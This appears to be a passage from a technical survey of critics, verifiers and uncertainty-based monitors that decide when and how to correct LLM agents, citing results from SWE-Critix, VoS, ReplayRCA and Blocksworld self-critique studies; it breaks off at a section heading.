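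Weak selectors can do worse with more candidates. This sometimes happened to scorers that Shum and colleagues trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, and it happened to the outcome reward model in Xi and colleagues' experiments when the search widened. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that critics trained only on benchmark runs did no better than guessing on real users' projects, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.48. Their critic also learned from real interactions, partly from how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. On the SWE-bench tasks where the choice could matter, it beat a random choice among eight attempts by 15.9 points.

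An agent's own confidence can help determine when to restart it. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the end of a run separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85, but no signal they tested halfway through exceeded 0.60. They attribute this to agents repeatedly switching lines of search, so that early confidence often concerns a route they later drop. For a similar number of steps, restarting after a low-confidence answer was more accurate than pausing the agent mid-run to reflect. The halfway signal was stronger on command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78, so the case for waiting until the end of a run is weaker there.

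### SWE-Critix: a verdict on a whole coding run

*SWE-Critix* trains a verifier that could make such choices for coding agents. The verifier reads a complete trajectory, writes an analysis, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent solved the problem. The training data come from a public collection of 258,000 trajectories, all by one agent, with test results for each. The training set excludes trajectories that are longer than 64,000 tokens or have no submitted patch.

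In the first stage of training, GPT-5.5 compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem and explains what made the difference. The developers rewrite these explanations as judgments of single attempts, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters learns to produce them. This stage uses 10,390 trajectories, about 9% of the training data. In the second stage, the Qwen3 model judges the remaining trajectories without any sample explanations and receives +1 if its verdict matches the test results and −1 if it doesn't.

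| On 43,445 test trajectories | Accuracy | Successful runs recognised | Failed runs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After imitation | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

The original model recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed runs, so it was useless as a verifier. About 66% of the test runs were successful, so a verifier that always answered "yes" would match the accuracy of the model after imitation. The final model was 12 points more accurate than that rule overall, but on R2E-Gym, the smallest of the three sources of test problems, it scored 62% where the rule would have scored 68%.

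The final model would be moderately useful as a filter. Of the runs it approved, 82% were correct, compared with 66% of all runs. But the test mixes attempts at different problems, so a verifier can do well partly by recognising which problems are easy. *SWE-Critix* doesn't measure how well the model can choose between two attempts at the same problem. The model also answers only yes or no, so it can't rank two attempts it has approved. The developers leave it to later work to test whether the written analysis could help an agent repair a failed run.

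### What bare warnings can't rule out

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an intervention's success depends more on how an agent absorbs corrections mid-run than on how well the critic predicts failure. Their experiments support this for the interventions they tested. But a message that something may be wrong gives an agent little to absorb, because it doesn't name an error, cite evidence or suggest a next step. An agent that already has a correct answer can act on such a message only by changing that answer.

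The researchers chose simple interventions as baselines because a developer would try these first. They argue that anything more complex would have at least as high a disruption rate, but this doesn't follow. An agent may find it easier to ignore a critique that names a specific mistake when the mistake isn't there, so such a critique could disrupt less than a vague warning. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that more targeted corrections might disrupt less.

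A trained critic that gives specific advice can achieve far more than these alarms did. Caddie, the critic of Polezhaev and colleagues, did so on MuSiQue and ALFWorld. Detailed advice isn't enough by itself, since Kimi K3, without training as a critic, lowered its own score with its critiques. Caddie was trained on how its advice affected the agent, whereas the alarm in *The Intervention Paradox* was trained only to predict how undisturbed runs would end.

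## The stepwise outcome table: where in a trajectory a correction helps

*From Uncertainty to Action* tests whether a correction would save an agent's run, and at which step, because a prediction that the run will fail doesn't show either. The researchers took 1,864 runs and, after each step except the last, added a correction and let the agent continue to the end. They did this with four kinds of correction, producing about 82,000 continuations. They call the results the stepwise outcome table.

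### Four kinds of correction

The runs come from two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on 932 tasks. Of these, 258 are from AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and tests check the apps' final state. The rest are from ALFWorld and WebShop.

To test a correction after step t, the harness replays the recorded steps up to t, inserts one message into the agent's context and lets the agent carry on. The message comes from one of four mechanisms:

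- **Reflection.** The agent's own model compares the current state with each requirement of the task and names the first gap to close. The message also tells the agent to reflect like this before every later action.
- **Critic feedback.** The same model acts as a critic and checks the work in a copy of the environment restored to step t. It then writes a critique and a corrected next step, or sends no message if it finds no problem.
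- **Stronger-model assistance.** DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the next action, and the agent must run it unchanged.
- **Memory-based guidance.** The agent's model reads the run together with a note on mistakes that this agent often made on other tasks. It returns a diagnosis and up to three next actions, followed by the note.

Only stronger-model assistance uses a second model, so the critic here is a form of self-critique, though it has access to the environment. Memory-based guidance is also close to a global critic because it diagnoses the run so far and proposes what to do next.

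The steering outcome is the change in the task score S:

Δₘ(τ, t) = S(τ′) − S(τ)

where τ is the original run and τ′ is the run that results from using mechanism m after step t. If a failed AppWorld run succeeds after a critique at step 6, the critic's outcome at step 6 is +1. A successful run already has the full score, so its outcomes can only be zero or negative. The table therefore records disruptions as well as recoveries.

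### Whether to intervene

The researchers wanted to know whether an agent's uncertainty could guide interventions. At every step they computed 14 measures of uncertainty, mostly from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. Token entropy, for example, is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens. Another measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its step is correct.

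These measures help to detect failure. On complete AppWorld runs, a classifier that used all 14 had an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But when a mechanism intervened at a random step in successful runs, it lowered their average score. This was true of every mechanism, and the drop was as large as 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. AppWorld tasks either pass or fail, so the worst mechanism for each agent had a disruption rate of 14% for Gemma and 32% for Qwen. Qwen completed 65.5% of the tasks without intervention. At a disruption rate of 32%, it would lose 21 percentage points, and the mechanism would have to rescue 61% of the failures to break even.

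A high risk of failure doesn't mean an intervention will help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, paused ALFWorld runs and tried three options from the same point: continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Rescaling the risk scores to improve calibration can't separate these cases, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

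Training the monitor on a different target did help. The test measured regret, the average utility lost compared with the best option. With the same inputs, learning method and decision rule, a monitor trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.51, while one trained to predict the utility of handing over had a regret of 0.09. That comparison used an idealised expert, but Zhang and colleagues also tested 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of the runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48%, and only 37% of all runs succeeded.

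### Where to intervene

*From Uncertainty to Action* ranks the 14 measures by how well they separate failed runs from successful ones, and again by how well they pick out the steps of a failed run where a correction helps. The best measures for detecting failure were not the best for finding these steps, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

P(True) is the clearest example. For Qwen, its AUROC for detecting failure was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Yet it was the most consistent predictor of where a correction would help, with an AUROC above 0.5 for both agents and all four mechanisms. It was still a weak predictor. Within a typical failed run, its correlation with the benefit of memory-based guidance was 0.15. For each of the 14 measures, that correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs.

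This is difficult partly because uncertainty can have different causes. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how token entropy relates to the benefit of extra computation, such as trying out several candidate actions before choosing one. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the correlation was −0.16 with one model and +0.43 with another. Their explanation is that an agent may be uncertain because it has several good options, in which case comparing them helps, or because it lacks the evidence it needs, in which case more computation can make things worse. A rule that always intervenes when uncertainty is high will therefore sometimes intervene at the wrong moments.

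### Why the first error may be the wrong place

*From Uncertainty to Action* used hindsight judgments of each step to test whether the first wrong step is a good place to intervene. In runs that a correction could rescue, intervening helped most at steps in the middle, while the first step judged incorrect was in the last third. Interventions at steps judged incorrect also gained less than those at steps judged correct.

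The timing of the message probably explains some of this. A message at step t arrives after that step has run. Suppose an agent pays the wrong person at step 9 because it never looked up the account. A correction at step 9 comes after the payment, but a reminder at step 5 to look up the account could prevent it, even if the agent did nothing wrong at step 5.

A later step can also be a good place to repair an early mistake. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or issuing the right amount at step 40 can fix the run. If only the original error were labeled, only the repair at step 5 would count as correct.

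One benchmark measures how much a correction helps. A model reads a failed run from a simulated retail office and replaces one action, and the original agent continues from there five times. The score is the success rate of those continuations minus the success rate when the agent repeats its own action from the same point. In one 44-step run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five of each model's five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five after the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. All five continuations then failed, whereas three of five succeeded when the agent repeated the original refund.

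No single part of a run is always the best place for a correction. In *ReplayRCA*, repairs made 50% to 75% of the way through a run raised success least, by 27 points, and repairs at the final step raised it most, by 90. This differs from the pattern in the stepwise outcome table, but models mostly chose the final step when a run had failed for lack of one last action. A replacement action can also do things that a message can't. When the problem is missing information about the goal or its constraints, the correction has to come early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that supplying such information significantly improved results only up to 30% of the way through a run.

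Agents fix some errors without outside correction. In the study by Duan and colleagues, the median time to recover from these errors was two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks. After recovering from one error, agents also recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of later errors of other types. They may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

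Finding the right step to correct can be harder during a run than afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs in *ReplayRCA* raised success by 45 points when it read the complete failed run, but by 31 when it watched the same runs live and could intervene once. In 40% of the live runs, it intervened before the step it had picked after reading the complete run. Three other models showed no clear difference between repairing live and after the fact.

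### VoS: an estimated value for each step

The researchers behind the stepwise outcome table used it to train a monitor called VoS, short for Value of Steering. For each step, VoS estimates

Vₘ(τ, t) = E[ Δₘ(τ, t) | u₁, …, u_T ]

where each u contains the 14 uncertainty scores of one step. In words, it is the expected change in the task score if mechanism m intervenes after step t. VoS doesn't read the text of the run. It gets only the uncertainty scores and the step numbers, and when it decides to intervene, another component writes the message. In the main version, that message is memory-based guidance.

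Offline, VoS has access to the scores for the whole run, but not the result, and rolls the run back to the step with the highest estimated value if that value reaches a threshold. Online, it has access only to the steps so far and, starting at step 3, intervenes at the first step whose estimated value reaches the threshold.

The researchers set the threshold by limiting the share of successful runs that the monitor may interrupt. If the training data contain 200 successful runs and the limit is 10%, they take the highest estimated value in each of those runs and set the threshold so that only 20 of these values reach it. They choose the limit, between 5% and 30%, by its results on the training data. It isn't guaranteed to hold on new runs. The limit counts every successful run that VoS interrupts, including those that still succeed afterwards. The refresh policy of Xiao and colleagues instead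 limited the share of runs with correct observations that the refresh turned from success into failure.

### Gains from 1 to 26 points

The table gives the average score or success rate in percent, depending on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | VoS offline | VoS online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
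| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

VoS improved on the agent alone in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. Nearly half of the total gain comes from Qwen's two results on ALFWorld, and without them the average is 4.9 points. On AppWorld, Qwen gained only about one point.

The researchers also compared VoS with the triggers of five earlier uncertainty-based methods. VoS beat the best of them in 11 of the 12 settings, and its average lead across all 12 was 2.9 points. It also led in 11 settings when every method used memory-based guidance. Intervening once in every run raised Qwen's score on ALFWorld from 52.5 to 69.0 but lowered its score on AppWorld by 9.9 points. Removing VoS's limit on disturbing successful runs reduced its gains in nine of the 12 settings.

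Some of the gain comes from rerunning part of the task. Restarting from the same step without a message could change the result, even though both agents ran at temperature zero. After subtracting that effect, VoS's offline gain on ALFWorld fell from 10.7 to 5.0 points for Gemma and from 25.9 to 17.3 for Qwen. Its online gain for Qwen on AppWorld disappeared.

Reruns can vary even at temperature zero. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed multi-agent tasks, and only 68% of the reruns failed in the same way.

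### How the critic compared with the other mechanisms

The four mechanisms overlapped somewhat in which failed runs they could rescue, but hardly at all in the steps where they helped. Within a run, the correlation between two mechanisms' benefits across steps averaged only 0.02 to 0.19, depending on the pair. So a step where the critic helps may be a poor place for a stronger model to take over.

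The researchers trained a separate monitor for each mechanism, and another monitor that could choose a different mechanism at each step. The table shows the gains in points over Gemma alone.

| Mechanism | AppWorld offline / online | ALFWorld offline / online | WebShop offline / online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based guidance | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| Reflection | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |
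| Critic | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| Stronger model | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Choice at each step | 3.5 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 7.4 | 4.7 / 5.5 |

The critic helped in all six settings, but its online gain on AppWorld was only 0.2 points. Its average gain was 3.3 points, about the same as the stronger model's and half that of memory-based guidance. On WebShop the critic came close to memory-based guidance. Choosing the mechanism at each step was no better overall than always using memory-based guidance.

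The memory note and the critic had different information, so the comparison doesn't show that memory is better than critique. The note listed mistakes the agent had often made on the same benchmark, while the critic had to find the problem without that list. A critic given the same note might do as well. That would fit the results of Caddie and Critique-Guided Improvement, whose critics learned from the kinds of task they reviewed and beat much larger general models.

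The critic may not have used its access to the environment much, either. On AppWorld, Gemma needed about three model calls per critique, enough to look something up before giving a verdict. Qwen averaged 1.06 calls, so it apparently wrote nearly all its critiques without first checking the apps. Qwen's critiques also used the most tokens of the four kinds of message, about 20,000 each, or 19% of the total for an intervention.

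### Measured outcomes against step labels

To test whether the outcome table was worth building, the researchers trained the same monitor on other targets. These are the AppWorld results for Gemma, which completed 69.0% of the tasks alone:

| Training target | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run failed | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Whether an intervention helped, yes or no | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Whether the step was correct | 71.6% | 72.6% |
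| Expected result without intervention | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Measured change in score | 73.4% | 73.6% |

The third and fourth targets are two kinds of process-reward label, and the fourth resembles what AgentPRM predicts. Neither label indicates what a correction would change, so it makes sense that the measured outcomes worked better. But they beat the best process-reward label by only 1.8 points offline and 1.0 online. Each test set had 129 tasks, so these are differences of one to three tasks, on one benchmark with one agent. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on ALFWorld, which is stronger evidence that monitors should learn from the outcomes of interventions.

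The monitor also benefited from having all 14 uncertainty measures. Self-evaluation, the group that includes P(True), was the best single group in nine of the 12 settings, but the best group varied with the benchmark and the agent. Asking the agent to state its confidence was much less useful, because Gemma's stated confidence was at the maximum for 86% of its steps.

### The cost of measuring every step

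A stepwise outcome table takes many agent steps to build. The runs in this table averaged about 12 steps. Continuing a 12-step run from each of its first 11 steps takes 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66 agent steps per mechanism, if the corrected runs are as long as the original. Four mechanisms take 264 steps, 22 times as many as the original run. The researchers concede that each new benchmark, agent and mechanism needs its own measurements.

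It may be enough to measure only some of the outcomes. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of their controller's gain with a quarter of the extra continuations, chosen where the predictions were most uncertain. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a way to combine a few replays with many predictions. It estimates the effect of an action as

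d + (S/q)·(Δ − d)

where d is the predicted effect, q is the probability of replaying that action, Δ is the measured effect, and S is 1 if the replay takes place and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is 0.3, the true effect is 0.5 and a quarter of actions get a replay. The estimate is 1.1 with a replay and 0.3 without one, which averages out at 0.5. Individual estimates are noisy, but they are right on average even when the predictor is biased.

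Like Caddie's training, all these methods need an environment that the harness can rewind. Luan and colleagues restart the system and feed it the recorded model outputs and tool results until it reaches the point of intervention. They check that each request matches the original. This reproduces the earlier history reliably only if the harness can also reset, isolate or restore anything outside the system that matters to the task.

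VoS also needs the agent's token probabilities, so the researchers could test it only on models with open weights. Developers whose interface to a model hides those probabilities would have to build the monitor from other signals.

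## Self-critique of plans: the Blocksworld experiments and the conditions for success

In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, a program can check every step of a plan exactly, so researchers can compare a model's critique with the program's results and count each kind of mistake. On most agent tasks, they can find out whether a critique helped only by running the task to the end. In 2023, GPT-4 was poor at critiquing its own Blocksworld plans. Two years later, a study of Gemini 1.5 Pro reported large gains from self-critique on the same kind of problem.

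### Blocksworld and its exact checker

A Blocksworld problem consists of a starting arrangement of blocks on a table and a goal arrangement. A hand, which can hold one block at a time, can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one from another, or stack one on another. Each of these four actions has preconditions. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it.

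Let s₀ be the set of facts that are true at the start. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid if every action satisfies

pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁, where sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ)

and sₙ contains all the goal facts. Here pre(a) is the set of preconditions of action a, and add(a) and del(a) are the facts that the action makes true and false. A program called VAL works through the plan in this way and names the first illegal action.

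Suppose blocks 5, 2, 1 and 4 form a tower, from top to bottom, and block 3 lies on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5, and 1 on 4. Six actions are enough: unstack 5, put it down, unstack 2, stack it on 5, pick up 3, and stack it on 2. A plan that puts block 3 on block 2 and then tries to pick up block 2 is invalid, because block 2 is no longer clear.

Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses misleading names, such as "feast" for unstacking. VAL handles both versions equally well, but a model that relies on familiar words will struggle with Mystery Blocksworld.

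### GPT-4 as a critic of its own plans

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write a plan and then, under a separate prompt, check it against the rules. If GPT-4 found a fault, its explanation went into the next planning prompt. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds. Out of 100 problems, GPT-4 solved 40 in a single attempt, 55 with self-critique and 88 when the plan validator VAL did the checking.

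Self-critique therefore raised the score. The paper's abstract describes it as harmful, which is true only in comparison with VAL. Valmeekam and colleagues concede that the 15-point gain may come from the extra attempts.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended this work to other puzzles. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved in each domain. A sound checker is a program whose verdict is always right.

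| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Self-critique with step-by-step checking | 32 | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Sound checker, verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh attempts, sound checker | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh attempts, sound checker | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

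In the last two rows, GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, without feedback, until the checker accepted an answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come mostly from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. The results in three of the four columns support this conclusion, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87, well above the score for 25 fresh attempts. In the 2023 experiment, the same change raised the score from 74% to 86%, though on only 50 problems. Listing every error didn't improve on naming the first one in either study.

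### Approving wrong plans and rejecting right ones

A critic can approve a wrong solution (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Stechly and colleagues measured both rates for GPT-4 on a mixture of its own solutions and specially constructed ones.

| Domain | Wrong solutions approved | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
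| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every proposed solution. A typical critique of a colouring cited a nonexistent link between two points of the same colour. Each false rejection led to a new attempt, and the loop often timed out with a worse solution than it started with, which explains the fall from 16 to 2.

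The Blocksworld rates look more balanced, but the loop magnifies the false-positive rate. GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 wrong plans that Valmeekam and colleagues found at the end of their runs, a false-positive rate of 84%. This overstates how often GPT-4 approves a wrong plan in a single check, because the loop stops at the first approval and so most final plans are approved ones. In a breakdown by source, GPT-4 approved 17 of 45 wrong plans it had generated itself, or 38%. Even at that rate, a run that produced five wrong plans in a row would have a 91% chance of stopping on one of them if the checks were independent.

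In Game of 24, step-by-step checking raised the share of correct verdicts from 87% to 98.8%. Self-critique then solved 32 problems, close to the 38 solved with a sound checker, though each check took 17 times as many output tokens. This result gets little attention in a paper known for its negative findings, but it suggests that self-critique can work when the model can actually carry out the check.

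### Errors that author and critic share

A model that misreads a rule while writing a plan may misread it again while checking the plan, but the Blocksworld experiment provides little evidence of this. GPT-4 rejected 25 of 40 of its own plans that contained an illegal action, and 70 of 100 plausible plans that the researchers had constructed with the same kind of fault. That difference is small enough to be chance. The gap was larger with randomly generated plans, where GPT-4 rejected all 100, compared with 28 of its own 45 wrong plans, but random plans are easy to reject. The experiment mainly shows that plausible plans are hard to check, whether or not the model wrote them.

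GPT-4 was worse at explaining why a plan failed than at judging whether it was valid. Stechly and colleagues asked it to name the first illegal action and the precondition that action violated. It did so correctly for 8 of the 100 constructed plans and for none of the 40 plans it had generated itself.

One way to reduce shared errors is to hide the answer from the critic. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues tested this with eight open-weight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). Each model wrote questions about the facts and calculations behind its answer, answered them without seeing the original response, and then compared the new answers with that response. The share of wrong answers flagged rose from 55% to 59%, with no rise in false alarms. The gain may be small because much of the problem lies in missing knowledge,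 which a fresh prompt can't supply.

Shared errors can't explain every loss, since critiques from a different model also lowered some scores in the Caddie experiments.

### LLM-Modulo: leaving the checks to programs

Kambhampati and colleagues drew a practical conclusion from the early results. In their LLM-Modulo design, the language model proposes plans and external critics decide whether to accept them. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, built a version for TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip requests such as three days in Myrtle Beach for one person on $1,400. The prompt already contained the available flights, hotels and restaurants, so the model only had to plan. One round works like this:

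1. The model writes an itinerary, and a second call to the model converts it into a structured format.
2. A format critic checks that no field is missing.
3. Other critics check the hard constraints, such as the budget and room type, and common-sense ones, such as not repeating a restaurant.
4. A controller collects the complaints and adds them to the next prompt.

The loop ends when every critic approves or after ten rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6% (from 8 to 37 of the 180 requests). GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 0% to 5%. Reaching 5% took both kinds of critic, since its success rate was 2.8% with the common-sense critics alone and 1.6% with the hard-constraint critics alone.

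The critics were built from the benchmark's own constraints, so they used nearly the same information as its grader. An ordinary travel-planning program wouldn't have such a complete list of constraints. The results table also has no row for ten attempts made without feedback and then filtered by the critics, so it doesn't show how much the feedback itself contributed.

Language models can also help build the critics. GPT-4-Turbo wrote code for eight of the checks, including the budget check, and Gundawar and colleagues typically had to make only small corrections, such as fixing a function call. Writing checks may be a better use of the model than reviewing every plan, because a developer can test the code once and it will then apply the same rule every time.

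### A prompt that makes the model simulate the plan

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, returned to the setting without external checks. Their critique prompt contains the formal rules of the domain, the problem and the proposed plan, and in effect has the model carry out VAL's procedure in writing. For every action, the model must look up the preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state, without skipping a step. It must then state whether the plan is correct, is wrong, or doesn't reach the goal.

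If the model rejects the plan, the plan and its critique go into the next planning prompt, for up to ten rounds of critique. In most experiments, the planning prompt also contains 16 solved examples. VAL grades the final plan but is not used in the loop.

The paper includes a run on the tower of blocks described above. In the first plan, the model put block 3 on block 2 and later tried to pick up block 2. The critic found the illegal action but also wrongly claimed that block 2 wasn't on the table. In the second plan, the model tried to lift block 3 from under block 5. In the third, it reached the goal in six actions, then picked up block 1 with an action that works only for blocks on the table. In the fourth, it lifted block 1 correctly and put it straight back, and the critic approved this clumsy but valid plan.

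The table gives success rates for an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Logistics, the model plans deliveries by truck and plane. In Mini-Grid, it plans how a robot moves through rooms where some doors need keys.

| Problems | One attempt | Self-critique | Loop with VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
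| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Self-critique achieved about 95% of the gain from VAL on ordinary Logistics problems but only 30% on the hard Mini-Grid ones. Mini-Grid prompts are long and sometimes hit the length limit, which ends the loop early. In Blocksworld, most of the remaining mistakes came from the critic approving wrong plans. When the critic checked each plan five times and took a majority vote, success on the smaller Blocksworld problems rose to 89.3%. Success on Mystery Blocksworld rose to 37.8%, level with VAL, so the model's ability to check plans was no longer the limit there, but its ability to write them was.

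Results varied more across ten other problem types, each with 21 problems and one solved example. Success rose from 4.7% to 91.4% in a satellite-scheduling domain and from 0% to 7.6% in a planetary rover domain. The results omit one of the ten, a tiling domain, because no method could solve it.

The ablations removed parts of the critique prompt one after another, on 1,000 Blocksworld problems where single attempts succeeded 55% to 57% of the time.

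| Critique prompt | Success rate | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples, five votes | 84.6% | 14,000 |
| Eight examples, two votes | 84.5% | 12,200 |
| Eight examples, one check | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| No examples | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Also without the domain rules | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three-part check | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 57.5% | 3,400 |

With the last prompt, which still asks for step-by-step reasoning, the gain nearly vanishes, probably because the critic approved too many plans immediately. Each round takes two calls, so the number of calls implies an average of only 1.7 attempts per problem, compared with about three for the full prompt without examples.

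Voting probably helped by making approval stricter. A tie counts as a rejection, so with two votes the critic approves a plan only if both votes are for approval. Two votes worked as well as five.

### Model, prompt, examples or repeated attempts

The ablations are strong evidence that the prompt mattered, since they changed it but kept the model and loop the same. The newer model doesn't explain the gains by itself. Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with one solved example and the critique templates from Stechly and colleagues. When the problems were in ordinary English, as they had been for GPT-4, self-critique raised success only from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% with step-by-step checking. GPT-4's success rate had risen from 40% to 55%.

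When the templates stayed the same but the problems were in formal notation, Gemini's score rose from 40.3% to 47.3%, and with step-by-step checking it rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. Each precondition is explicit in the notation, which probably makes checking easier. Step-by-step checking had not improved GPT-4's score on Blocksworld, though its problems were in English.

The model still has to be good enough to follow the procedure. With the new prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%. The smaller, 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld.

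Solved examples helped the model write better first plans, but eight examples in the critique prompt added only 0.2 points. The effect of repeated attempts is harder to judge because the study, like the one on Retroformer, has no baseline that samples new attempts without written feedback. In this study, the same critic could have decided when to stop sampling. GPT-4's Blocksworld results suggest that both repeated attempts and feedback help. With a sound checker, 15 fresh attempts solved 68 problems, and attempts that also received the first error solved 87.

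The gain may also come from letting the model reason in writing. The planning prompt tells the model to output only the plan, so it does not write out its reasoning about the states until the critique. A planning prompt that allowed such reasoning might have produced better first plans, leaving less for the critic to fix. If so, the gain should be smaller for current reasoning models, which can work through the plan before they answer.

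### Questions without an exact check

Most answers, unlike Blocksworld plans, can't be checked against a list of preconditions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-critique on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA). The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key.

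| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds | Loop with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 36.5% | – |

The answer key prevents the model from replacing a correct answer, much as the success signal did in Reflexion. On multiple-choice questions, it also lets the model reach the correct answer by elimination. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. On the rest, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often seem somewhat relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it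 towards one of them.

The wording of the prompt affected how much accuracy fell. The default prompt for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 asked for "any serious problems". After one round with that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% on GSM8K. When the prompt instead asked it to verify the answer and explain, it fell only to 91.0%, a loss of one question out of 200. Llama 2's accuracy fell with all three prompts that Huang and colleagues tried.

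Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from a weak first prompt. On a task that requires a sentence containing a given list of words, a self-correction method had raised scores from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its feedback prompt described the requirements more clearly than its first prompt did. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. In another test, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other for two rounds and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over as many independent answers as the debate had generated scored 88.2%.

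### Detecting, locating and correcting

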